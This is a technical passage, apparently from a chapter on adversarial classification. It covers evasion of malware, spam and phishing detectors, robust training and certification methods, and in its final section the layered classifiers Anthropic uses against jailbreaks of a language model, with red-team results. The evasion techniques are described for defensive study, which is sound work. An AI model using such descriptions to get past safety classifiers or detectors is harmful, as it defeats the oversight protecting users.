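| On program files | The type of features, and the score for each query | 87% | 94.9% |

Testing only the attack on feature values would have made the undefended detector seem useless, but it still detected 87% of the malware when the attacker had to produce a working file. That requirement may not explain the whole difference, because the attacker who changed files also knew less.

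Both defences further trained the detector on altered examples, and neither protected against the attack the other was meant to stop. A detector can therefore do very well in a feature-space test and be no harder to evade with real files. The defence that achieved 94.9% reduced ordinary detection only slightly. A more thorough version raised the figure to 96.8%, but reduced detection of ordinary malware by 32% to 44% and required about 77 times the resources for training.

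A contest at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning tested Android malware detectors in both ways, with separate tracks for altered features and altered apps. Entrants had to keep false positives at or below 1%. DeepTrust won, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that it beat the next-best entry by up to 266% on altered features and up to 217% on altered apps. These relative margins don't measure how much malware DeepTrust caught. If they compare detection rates, the next-best entry caught at most about 27% and 32% of the altered malware where the gaps were widest, since no detector can catch more than 100%.

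### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in a commercial product, Cylance PROTECT, which used a neural network to recognise malware. The network was strongly biased towards rating files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files without changing the harmful code, the product passed most of them.

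According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false positives. Making such an exception for files that share some traits with a trusted program is risky, because anyone can copy the traits. An exception for one exact file, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint, would not have helped the attackers, because adding or changing any byte produces a different fingerprint. However, the owner needs a new fingerprint for every update of the game.

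CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes the flaw as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, too much reliance on specific details. Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the researchers published. It said it had made three changes:

- The part of the product that reads files now checks for manipulated features and keeps them from affecting the score.
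- The model detects when certain features carry too much weight.
- The features that were easiest to tamper with are gone.

The bypass's success rate is disputed. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as claiming that it worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT note gives about 85%, while Cylance measured 50% in internal tests. Cylance also rejected the description "universal bypass". Even 50% is a serious failure, because the attack took little effort and an attacker could try another file.

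Cylance said it had fully fixed the vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published version of the attack, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow other versions. It based this judgment on experience with image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. Later experiments on working files support CERT's general view but did not test Cylance's patched product.

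Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, separately criticized Skylight for publishing without the advance warning that most researchers would have given Cylance.

### Moving the text into a picture

A spammer can avoid a text classifier by sending the message as an image. Graham-Cumming listed this trick in 2003. It spread from 2004, and by the end of 2006 more than half of all spam was image spam. Mail programs displayed the image as soon as the recipient opened the email, while the filter found no text except the harmless words that many spammers added.

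Defenders responded by running OCR on the pictures and passing the words to an ordinary spam filter. They also stored fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then varied the pictures and distorted the letters, much as websites do in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Customers still had to be able to read the advertisement, but OCR failed at much milder distortion than people did.

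Some defenders therefore stopped trying to read the words and instead classified images by general properties, such as the number of colours and the area covered by text, or looked for signs of deliberately distorted letters. Image spam declined from mid-2007 and had almost disappeared in 2008, though it returned briefly in late 2011, when it reached 8% of spam. Better filters probably contributed to the decline, as did the size of the pictures, which reduced the number of messages a spammer could send in a given time. It is unclear which mattered more.

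QR codes are a more recent way of hiding a link in a picture. Microsoft counted 7.6 million phishing attacks with QR codes in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March, the highest monthly figure in at least a year. Of the March attacks, 70% arrived in PDF attachments and 24% in Word documents. Only 5% had the code in the body of the e-mail, but that number had more than quadrupled since February.

These counts cover attacks that Microsoft detected, so they do not measure how many got through, and some of the increase could come from better detection. QR codes still accounted for only about 0.7% of the 2.6 billion e-mail phishing threats in March.

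OCR doesn't help here because a QR code contains no letters. But the attacker is more constrained than in image spam. The victim's phone has to decode the picture, so a filter can usually decode it too and check the link like any other. Finding the codes takes the most computing time, since the filter has to render and search every page of every attached document. If it examines only the first page to save time, attackers can put the code on the second.

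An employee who scans the code often opens the link on a personal phone, outside the company's protections, so the mail filter may be the only chance to stop the attack.

### Web pages that hide from the scanner

A phishing page has to display correctly in the victim's browser, but it doesn't have to in the scanner that checks the link. Many attackers put a CAPTCHA in front of the page, so an automated scanner reaches only what looks like a routine security check. Microsoft counted 11.9 million such attacks in March 2026, more than twice as many as in February.

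One campaign sent over 1.2 million messages to more than 53,000 organisations between 23 and 25 February. Each had an attached image file that opened in the browser and fetched a CAPTCHA from the internet. Only recipients who solved it saw a fake sign-in page. In another campaign, on 17 March, more than 1.5 million messages contained little or no text beyond a subject line, so even a better text classifier would have had almost nothing to analyse. Their attachments sent the browser through an intermediate page to a CAPTCHA and then to a fake sign-in page.

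Blocking every page with a CAPTCHA would catch these attacks, but it would also block many harmless sites. The attacker must eventually show the victim the sign-in page, so a check in the victim's browser can examine the real page. This requires software on every device, doesn't protect private phones, and leaves less time to react than a check at the mail server.

### Features that are costly to change

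The practical rule is to choose features that attackers can't change without losing what they want. These depend on the kind of object:

| Object | Easy to change | Costly to change | What the defender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Unused text and code, proportions, file size | The harmful actions while it runs | Sandbox time; misses malware that stays inactive |
| Phishing page | Page code, wording, pictures | The mismatch between the company it imitates and its web address | Rendering the page and keeping a list of real addresses; misses companies not on the list |
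| Message with a QR code | Wording, colours, type of attachment | A link that a phone can read | Rendering and searching every page; misses links whose harmful page appears later |

Disguising content that must still work is difficult but possible. A phisher can blur a logo until the program no longer recognises the company, as some did in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues. Logo recognition works best as a defence when the changes needed to evade it also make victims suspicious.

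Gimenez and colleagues measured how much performance static Windows detectors lose by following the rule. They compared EMBER's several thousand features with 40 hand-picked ones that are hard to change without the malware's source code. Some of the 40 are traces of tampering, such as a removed digital signature. Others are counts that are easy for an attacker to raise but hard to lower, such as the number of imported functions.

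They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs, and measured ordinary performance on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 harmless ones. For each detector, they then took 200 malicious files that it had caught and ran eight black-box attacks on them, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. "Still caught" means that none of the eight succeeded:

| Classifier | 40 features: area under ROC curve | 40 features: still caught | EMBER: area under ROC curve | EMBER: still caught |
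|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, score never falls as features rise | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

For the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the 40 features cut attack success from 19% to 1.5% and reduced the area under the curve by only 1.6 points. The loss may be larger at the very low false-positive rates that a security product needs.

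The defense in the last row extends the idea behind non-negative weights from added content to any edit that cannot lower a feature. With the 40 features, no attack succeeded, but the area under the curve dropped to 76.2%. With EMBER, the same restriction gave no protection, because attackers can lower many of EMBER's features by adding content. The guarantee also depends on who the attacker is, because a malware developer can remove an imported function that someone who buys the finished malware may be unable to remove.

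Hand-picking features takes an expert who knows the attacks. Gimenez and colleagues also tried an automatic method that kept only the EMBER features whose values never fell in any of 1,033 altered programs. A random forest on these features had an area of 95.2% and no attack got past it, so it did better than the hand-picked set on both measures. However, the altered programs seem to have come from the same attack tools as the test, and a new kind of edit could lower features that those tools did not lower.

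Some features that are fragile on their own become useful in combination. If Windows offers two functions that create a file, an attacker can replace calls to one with calls to the other. This changes the number of calls to each function but not the total.

The main drawback of dynamic features is the computing time they take. Suppose a company receives 100,000 new programs a day and runs each one in a sandbox for three minutes. That takes 5,000 hours of sandbox time a day, or about 208 sandboxes running around the clock. If the company runs only the 5% of programs whose static scores are near the threshold, it needs about 10 sandboxes. But then an attacker who pads a program with enough harmless content to get a static score well below the threshold also avoids the sandbox. The company should therefore also run some low-scoring programs, chosen at random or by criteria that the attacker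 can't influence by padding.

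## Training a classifier to resist, and proving a bound

Features that are difficult to change make evasion harder however the classifier is trained. The designer can also train the classifier to handle disguises before they appear, which requires predicting which disguises people will use. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues derived such a prediction from the spammer's interests.

### Planning for the spammer's reply

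In their game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and pays one point for each word added. The filter's owner gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each blocked legitimate message. There are three steps:

1. The owner trains a naive Bayes filter on undisguised mail.
2. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that get it through, and makes them if they cost less than the 20 points at stake.
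3. The owner works out which disguise the spammer would choose for every possible spam message, and corrects the filter's probabilities.

Only one probability needs correcting, the chance that a spammer sends a given message $x'$. If $r(x)$ is what the spammer sends in place of $x$, the corrected value is

$$P'(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,r(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A message that scores just under the old threshold and contains a few good words now looks suspicious, because it is the easiest disguise for many blocked messages. The sum could have a huge number of terms, but Dalvi and colleagues found shortcuts that brought the average time below 5 milliseconds per message.

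They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the 10-point penalty, the filters missed this much spam:

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Corrected filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 (20%) | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 (100%) | 93 (19%) |
| Add words of up to 200 letters in total | 477 (99%) | 94 (20%) |
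| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 (85%) | 164 (34%) |

The corrected filter blocked at most one legitimate message, and the ordinary one blocked two.

These results depend on the strong assumption that each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose, and that the spammer also knows the filter. Dalvi and colleagues call this unlikely in practice but think a rough guess is usually possible. In the test, the spammer did exactly what the filter's owner had calculated, but the filter can fail if the spammer acts differently. If the old filter would block a message that is easy to disguise, a rational spammer never sends it undisguised, so the formula sets its corrected probability as spam to zero. A lazy spammer who sends it anyway gets it through. This is a serious flaw because real traffic contains plenty of undisguised spam.

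The training data must also be free of disguises, which is hard to arrange with spam collected from real mailboxes.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Good words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as good. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as good again.

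*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) looked instead for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In equilibrium, the defender has to pick at random from a small set of classifiers, each of which blocks whatever would benefit the attacker by more than a certain amount. This result also requires a lot of knowledge, including how ordinary users behave and what each attack is worth to the attacker. In practice, a spammer who can keep sending the same message will eventually reach one of the more lenient classifiers.

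### When the spammer's costs are uncertain

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, dropped the assumption of mutual knowledge. Their filter doesn't assume a single reply $r(x)$. It uses the probability $p(x\to x')$ that a spammer turns $x$ into $x'$:

$$P'(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x}p(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

To estimate this probability, a program simulates many spammers, randomly choosing each one's gains, costs, appetite for risk and beliefs about the filter. It then counts how many would choose that disguise. As long as some simulated spammers leave their message unchanged, the calculation no longer treats undisguised spam as impossible.

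On the Spambase data, where one good word raised the misses of naive Bayes from 19% to 50%, this filter missed 17.7%. With up to two added words, the results on three collections were:

| Collection | Naive Bayes: misses | Bayesian version: misses | Naive Bayes: false positives | Bayesian version: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 100% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 13.2% |
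| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

No mail provider could accept 13.2% false positives, but the improvement over naive Bayes is large in every row except false positives on Ling-Spam. Naveiro and colleagues also tested spammers whose beliefs differed from the ones they assumed. Their classifier's accuracy on Spambase stayed above 87%, while a version that treated the assumed beliefs as certain got worse as the difference grew. The two versions did about equally well when the spammers behaved as assumed.

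The method's main problem is computing time, because the filter has to consider every message that the spammer might have started from. If a message has 200 different words and the spammer added at most two of them, there are 20,101 possible originals. With exactly 20 added words, there are more than $10^{27}$. Sampling the candidates reduces the work (using half of them lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in the one-word test), but not enough when there are this many. The method also needs a classifier that gives a probability for the whole message, as naive Bayes does. Naveiro and colleagues leave extending the method to ordinary neural classifiers for later work.

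### Random and worst-case training examples

For neural networks, designers usually leave out the spammer's finances and just specify the set $A(x)$ of versions that an attacker could make of a message $x$. They then look for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier $f_\theta$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging version of each message, and training lowers the average of these losses. For harmless messages, $A(x)$ contains only $x$, since their senders don't disguise them.

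Random augmentation takes less computation than finding the maximum loss over $A(x)$. The designer adds randomly chosen members of $A(x)$ to the training data, each with the correct label. In adversarial training, a program searches $A(x)$ for the version that the current model gets most wrong, and the model trains on that version.

The invented spam filter and its message "guaranteed loan offer" can illustrate one round of adversarial training. If each word may stay or change to its synonym, the message has eight versions.

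1. The program scores all eight. Only "assured advance proposal" passes, with −0.7, and as a logistic regression the filter gives it a 33% probability of being spam.
2. The training step raises every weight that contributed to this score in proportion to the error, here 67%. With a step size of 0.5, the weights of the three words and the bias each rise by about 0.33.
3. The score of "assured advance proposal" rises to about 0.6, so the filter now blocks it. It was the lowest-scoring of the eight versions and still is, so the filter blocks all of them.

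The same step also makes the filter block the harmless message "Thanks in advance for the proposal," whose score rises from −0.9 to about 0.1. To push the weights back down, the designer needs the same round of training to include plenty of harmless messages that contain the substitute words.

Random augmentation would have had a one-in-eight chance of finding the one dangerous version in each draw, or a 41% chance in four draws. For longer texts the chance is negligible, because there are far more versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word in IMDB film reviews, and the median review had $10^{31}$ versions.

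### What the extra training achieves

Jia and colleagues measured how much random augmentation helps. They trained a small convolutional network to classify reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with a genetic algorithm that searched for the worst combination of words. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% after ordinary training and 35.2% with four random versions added per review. It remained low even when they tried adding up to 64 versions per review.

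Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, present a form of adversarial training that works with any learning method. It trains a classifier, finds the attacker's best disguise for each harmful training example, adds the new disguises to the data and trains again. It stops when the search finds no new disguises, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments on spam and handwritten digits. The data then include the best disguise of every harmful example against the final classifier, so the training loss is at least as large as the loss that attackers could cause on those examples. Minimising the training loss therefore limits the loss from attacks on them.

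This argument fails if the search misses the best disguise, and for many kinds of attack nobody has an efficient way to find it. Li and Vorobeychik reduce the risk by restarting the search from several random points. The argument also fails if the designer removes or down-weights the added examples to restore the original balance of harmful and harmless mail. Li and Vorobeychik report no significant harm to ordinary performance, but a designer who adds thousands of harmful examples should still set the threshold again using harmless mail.

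A classifier trained against a weak search for attacks can seem more robust than it is. Jia and colleagues cite a group led by Ebrahimi that trained models to resist character changes but could only use a fast search during training. A slower search at test time still found changes that fooled the models.

Adversarial training protects poorly against disguises absent from training, as the earlier results on misspelled spam, GradEscape and Windows malware showed. It is therefore best seen as protection against the attack program used in training and similar programs.

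The search takes up most of the computation. Jia and colleagues' genetic attack took over three hours for 1,000 reviews, so one pass through 20,000 training messages would take more than 60 hours. They decided against adversarial training because the search was so slow. Faster searches exist, but in the malware tests thorough training still took far more computation than a lighter version and added little protection.

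### Proving that no listed change works

Even if a search fails to find a disguise, one may still exist. Certification proves that no change within a defined set can alter the classifier's decision on a given input.

Suppose a message has ten replaceable words, and each position has five options, including the original word. There are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ versions. If the score adds up word by word, a program can bound it without checking every version. The program looks up the 50 word scores, takes the lowest of the five at each position and adds these ten scores to the bias. No version can score lower than this total, so if the total reaches the threshold, the filter blocks every version. The bound is exact because the ten lowest-scoring words form one of the versions.

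In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so choosing the lowest-scoring word at each position may not give the lowest total. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted to text, still treats positions separately but gives a less exact answer. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position, the program records the smallest and largest value that each number takes among the permitted words. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. For a weighted sum, the highest possible result combines the upper ends of the inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of those with negative weights. The last layer gives a range for the score, and if the whole range is on the correct side of the threshold, this proves that no combination of permitted words can change the classification.

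The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose a value $u$ lies between 1 and 3, depending on which synonym the attacker picks. One unit of the network calculates $2u$, another calculates $u$, and the score is the first minus the second. The score therefore equals $u$ and is never below 1. But the program keeps only a separate range for each unit, 2 to 6 for the first and 1 to 3 for the second, so its lower bound on the score is $2-3=-1$. With a threshold of 0, the program can't certify this message, even though no choice of synonym would get it through.

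Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to have narrow ranges. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. They started with narrow ranges around the original words and widened them gradually. Using the full ranges from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the program can prove that the network classifies every permitted version correctly. On 1,000 reviews, the convolutional network reached 74.2% certified accuracy, and the genetic attack lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%. The true worst-case accuracy must lie between these two figures, so the bound was nearly exact. For the network with random augmentation, certified accuracy was only 0.3%.

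The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Each training pass took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds.

They also considered giving all similar words the same representation, which would make substitutions harmless by design. But chains of similar words put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

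Interval bounds work badly for larger models because the ranges widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to use with BERT. Interval bounds are also less suited to models that split words into fragments than to models that read whole words, because a word and its synonym may split into different numbers of fragments.

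### A vote over random versions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. It uses a form of randomised smoothing. A program makes many random versions of a message, replacing each word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels each version, and the most common label becomes the final result.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between these sets. If an attacker replaces "loan" with "advance", the program draws from the set for "advance" instead. When the two sets share most of their words, most of the random versions could have come from either message, and the vote cannot change much. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its set that word $i$ has in common with the set of any permitted synonym. Even if the attacker replaces every word, the vote share of a class changes by at most

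$$q=1-\prod_i q_i$$

With two classes, the decision is safe if the winning class has more than $\tfrac12+q$ of the votes. The proof requires a word and its synonyms to have sets of equal size.

For ten replaceable words with sets of 100 that share at least 98 words, $q=1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18$, so the winning class needs about 68% of the votes. If the sets share only 90 words, $q$ is about 0.65 and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. An overlap of 98% is also too low for a review with 200 replaceable words. The method still works on many long reviews, probably because many words belong to small groups of synonyms that all have the same set, so their overlap is complete.

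No program can try every random version, so Ye and colleagues used 5,000 draws and allowed for sampling error. This allowance adds about 2.3 percentage points to the share of votes that the winner needs in the example. Sampling also makes the guarantee statistical, because the program has up to a 1% chance of certifying a message that doesn't qualify, a risk that interval bounds don't have.

The number of related words in each set controls a trade-off. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

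| Largest set of related words | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Large sets overlap more, which strengthens the proof, but they fill the random versions with unrelated words that make the review harder to classify.

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.35%. Ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under attack by TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, sorted into five classes, the convolutional network reached only 24.9%, and interval bounds reached 14.0%.

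Certified accuracy depends heavily on the list of permitted words, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. When Ye and colleagues ran Jia's method with their own synonym list, it certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews instead of 74.2%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) claims a clear lead over earlier methods with 76.45% on IMDB, which is less than Ye and colleagues reported for BERT. Its criticism that chains of synonyms in their method connect unrelated words is more useful than the ranking. In the paper's comparison, these connections reduced accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

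The newest methods also use votes. *CluCERT* (2025) applies them to large language models, and makes its random versions by masking some words and filling the gaps with similar ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) needs no synonym list. It deletes tokens at random and has the classifier vote on what remains. If it happens to delete a token that an attacker added, what remains could have come from the original message.

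Suppose the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, and 95% of the votes on the original message are for spam. If an attacker adds $k$ tokens, the program deletes all of them with probability $0.9^k$, so spam keeps at least $0.95\times0.9^k$ of the votes. Spam therefore keeps its majority if the attacker adds up to six tokens, whatever they are. A similar calculation guarantees a majority for up to five replaced tokens. Deleting 99% of the tokens would extend the guarantee to 63 additions, but a 200-token message would then shrink to two tokens on average.

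Long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens than short ones before the classifier fails, so Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with length. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about five more permitted edits, because with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a few hundred positions, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

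### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its set. The proofs by Jia's and Ye's groups cover only replacement words from a list, so an attacker can still add a sentence, use a synonym that isn't on the list or put a homoglyph in "loan". Normalising the text before classification removes many character tricks. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" option to every set, but they did not test it. Huang and colleagues' certificate covers any token but only a few edits, while spammers often add a hundred words or more, and a paraphrase changes nearly every word.

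The synonym list may also contain replacements that change the meaning. If it treats "loan" and "advance" as synonyms, a certificate for the spam message "Your loan is approved" proves that the filter also blocks "Your advance is approved", a legitimate message from the company's payroll office. Longer lists cover more disguises but create more false positives of this kind. In earlier studies, people who judged such replacements often disagreed that the meaning had stayed the same.

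Certified accuracy can also mislead when reported alone, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect certified accuracy on harmful messages. The results above are averages over positive and negative reviews, but a filter's owner needs to know the certified accuracy on harmful messages and the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Choosing between the methods

The threat model comes first, because it determines whether anyone can write down the set of changes.

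| Method | What the designer needs | Extra computing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game or Bayesian version | Estimates of the sender's costs; a model that gives probabilities for whole messages | High for each message | More than a few changes per message |
| Random augmentation | A program that makes disguises | Training grows with the number of copies | Rare, carefully chosen combinations |
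| Adversarial training | A strong search program and many harmless examples | A search for each harmful example in every round | Disguises unlike those in training |
| Interval bounds | A complete word list; a small network | Two to four times the training time; little in use | Large models; anything off the list |
| Vote over substitutions | A complete word list; any classifier | Thousands of runs per certificate | Anything off the list |
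| Vote over deletions | Any classifier that copes with missing words | Many runs per message | Long additions and paraphrase |

A certificate against synonym substitution would help the invented company's phishing filter little, because attackers can write whatever they like. Adversarial training would suit the filter better, using disguises from both real phishing pages and a search program. The training set should contain several kinds of disguise, but the designer should leave out at least one kind to test how well the filter resists kinds it has not seen.

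A word-list certificate makes more sense when bulk senders run one template through a synonym tool, because the defender can copy the tool's list, although the senders can change it. Interval bounds take less computation and are the better choice for that reason if a small network is accurate enough. By Jia and colleagues' figures, their certified training gives better overall accuracy than ordinary training once attackers alter more than about 11% of the inputs, assuming the attacks are as strong as the genetic algorithm.

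Voting works with larger models but takes a lot of computation at scale. At 5,000 runs per message, the mail provider with a million messages a day would need five billion runs a day. It could avoid most of them by certifying only a test sample and using a smaller vote, say 100 runs, for live mail. Live decisions would then be subject to some random error when the vote is close, and the smaller vote would still take 100 times as much computation as running the classifier once.

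Random augmentation is a reasonable start when money and examples of real disguises are scarce. It takes a few lines of code, works with any model, and can cover simple changes such as a single misspelling quite well, because such changes have few possible versions.

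## Other signals, query limits, human review and retraining

No training method stops every disguise, so a filter's owner also needs safeguards that still work when the text has fooled the classifier.

### Evidence outside the text

Rewriting a message doesn't change the age of the sender's account, the network it comes from, the site it links to or the number of people who reported the sender's last message. Platforms rarely publish how they use such signals, but Reddit once revealed some of them by accident. In 2021 an error briefly showed a volunteer moderator the reasons for automatic removals, as lyra (2026) recounts in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*. One log entry gives a comment a spam score of 0.73 and lists other information beside it:

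- The account was less than an hour and a half old, had −1 karma (points from other users' votes) and had four reports against it.
- The connection came through a named internet provider, and a "hosted: false" entry probably means that it did not come from a rented server.
- The entry also records the e-mail provider, the browser, its language settings and technical details of the encrypted connection.

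This is one person's account of screenshots taken within about an hour, nearly five years before publication. The entry lists what the system recorded, but not how much each item counted towards the removal.

Signals like these work better as features than as rules. Suppose 40% of harmful messages but only 1% of harmless ones come from accounts less than a day old. At the hypothetical provider with a million messages a day, a rule against new accounts would block 8,000 harmful messages and 9,800 harmless ones. Used as a feature, a new account multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 40. If the probability based on the text alone is 5%, the account's age raises it to about 68%, assuming that age and text are independent within each class.

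Attackers can fake some of these signals by buying old accounts, putting links on hacked but reputable sites, or using a legitimate mailing service, as the senders in the Microsoft campaign did. User reports are harder for a spammer to prevent, but they arrive only after somebody has received the message, so they help most against later copies. People also report posts they merely dislike, so a platform should give more weight to users whose earlier reports were correct.

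### When two layers miss the same messages

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful messages and fail independently, only 1% gets past both. If the same messages fool both, 10% does. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With two rates of 10%, this comes to $1\%+9\%\times\rho$.

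To measure the overlap, a tester runs both layers on the same disguised messages and records both decisions, even when one layer would already have blocked the message. For 1,000 messages, the result might be:

| | Second layer catches | Second layer misses |
|---|---|---|
| First layer catches | 840 | 60 |
| First layer misses | 60 | 40 |

Each layer misses 10% of the messages on its own, but the second misses 40% of those that get past the first. Together they miss 4%, four times the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent.

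The tester should repeat this for each kind of disguise. Suppose half the test messages contain misspellings, which never fool either layer, and half contain homoglyphs, which fool each layer 20% of the time, independently. Then 2% of all test messages pass both layers. An attacker who notices the difference will use only homoglyphs, and 4% of those messages will pass both layers.

Language models from different companies may share more errors than their owners expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer to test questions, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Both papers tested models on questions rather than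 disguised messages, so the results are a reason to measure shared errors in a filter, but they don't show how common those errors would be.

The owner also has to decide how to combine the layers. If each layer misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, the results are:

| Rule | Misses, independent layers | Misses, complete overlap | False positives, independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
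| Block if either layer flags | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 10% | 0.01% |

A cascade usually works like the second rule. A classifier that needs little compute scores every input and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement back to object detection in 2001. The first classifier needs a low threshold, because any input it doesn't flag never reaches the second.

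### Classifiers around a language model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of a layered system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each category, which were then translated and paraphrased.

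The researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One screens the user's request. The other scores, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, which was not part of that human test, was trained to block chemical-weapons content. It stopped over 95% of attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. It added 23.7% to computing costs and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The rise in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

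Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the human tests. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The comparison doesn't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because it doesn't include the output classifier's miss rate on all the attacks.

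Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. They then made the system cheaper with a cascade. Its first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing. The system averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens to keep one stray token from stopping an answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on a small Claude model also scores the exchange, and the final score is

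$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The table compares four versions. A method counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
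|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The exchange classifier uses about 40 times as much compute as the final system, and the older design uses almost 30 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% in their comparison. The new design therefore probably explains little of the drop from 0.38%.

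The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product.

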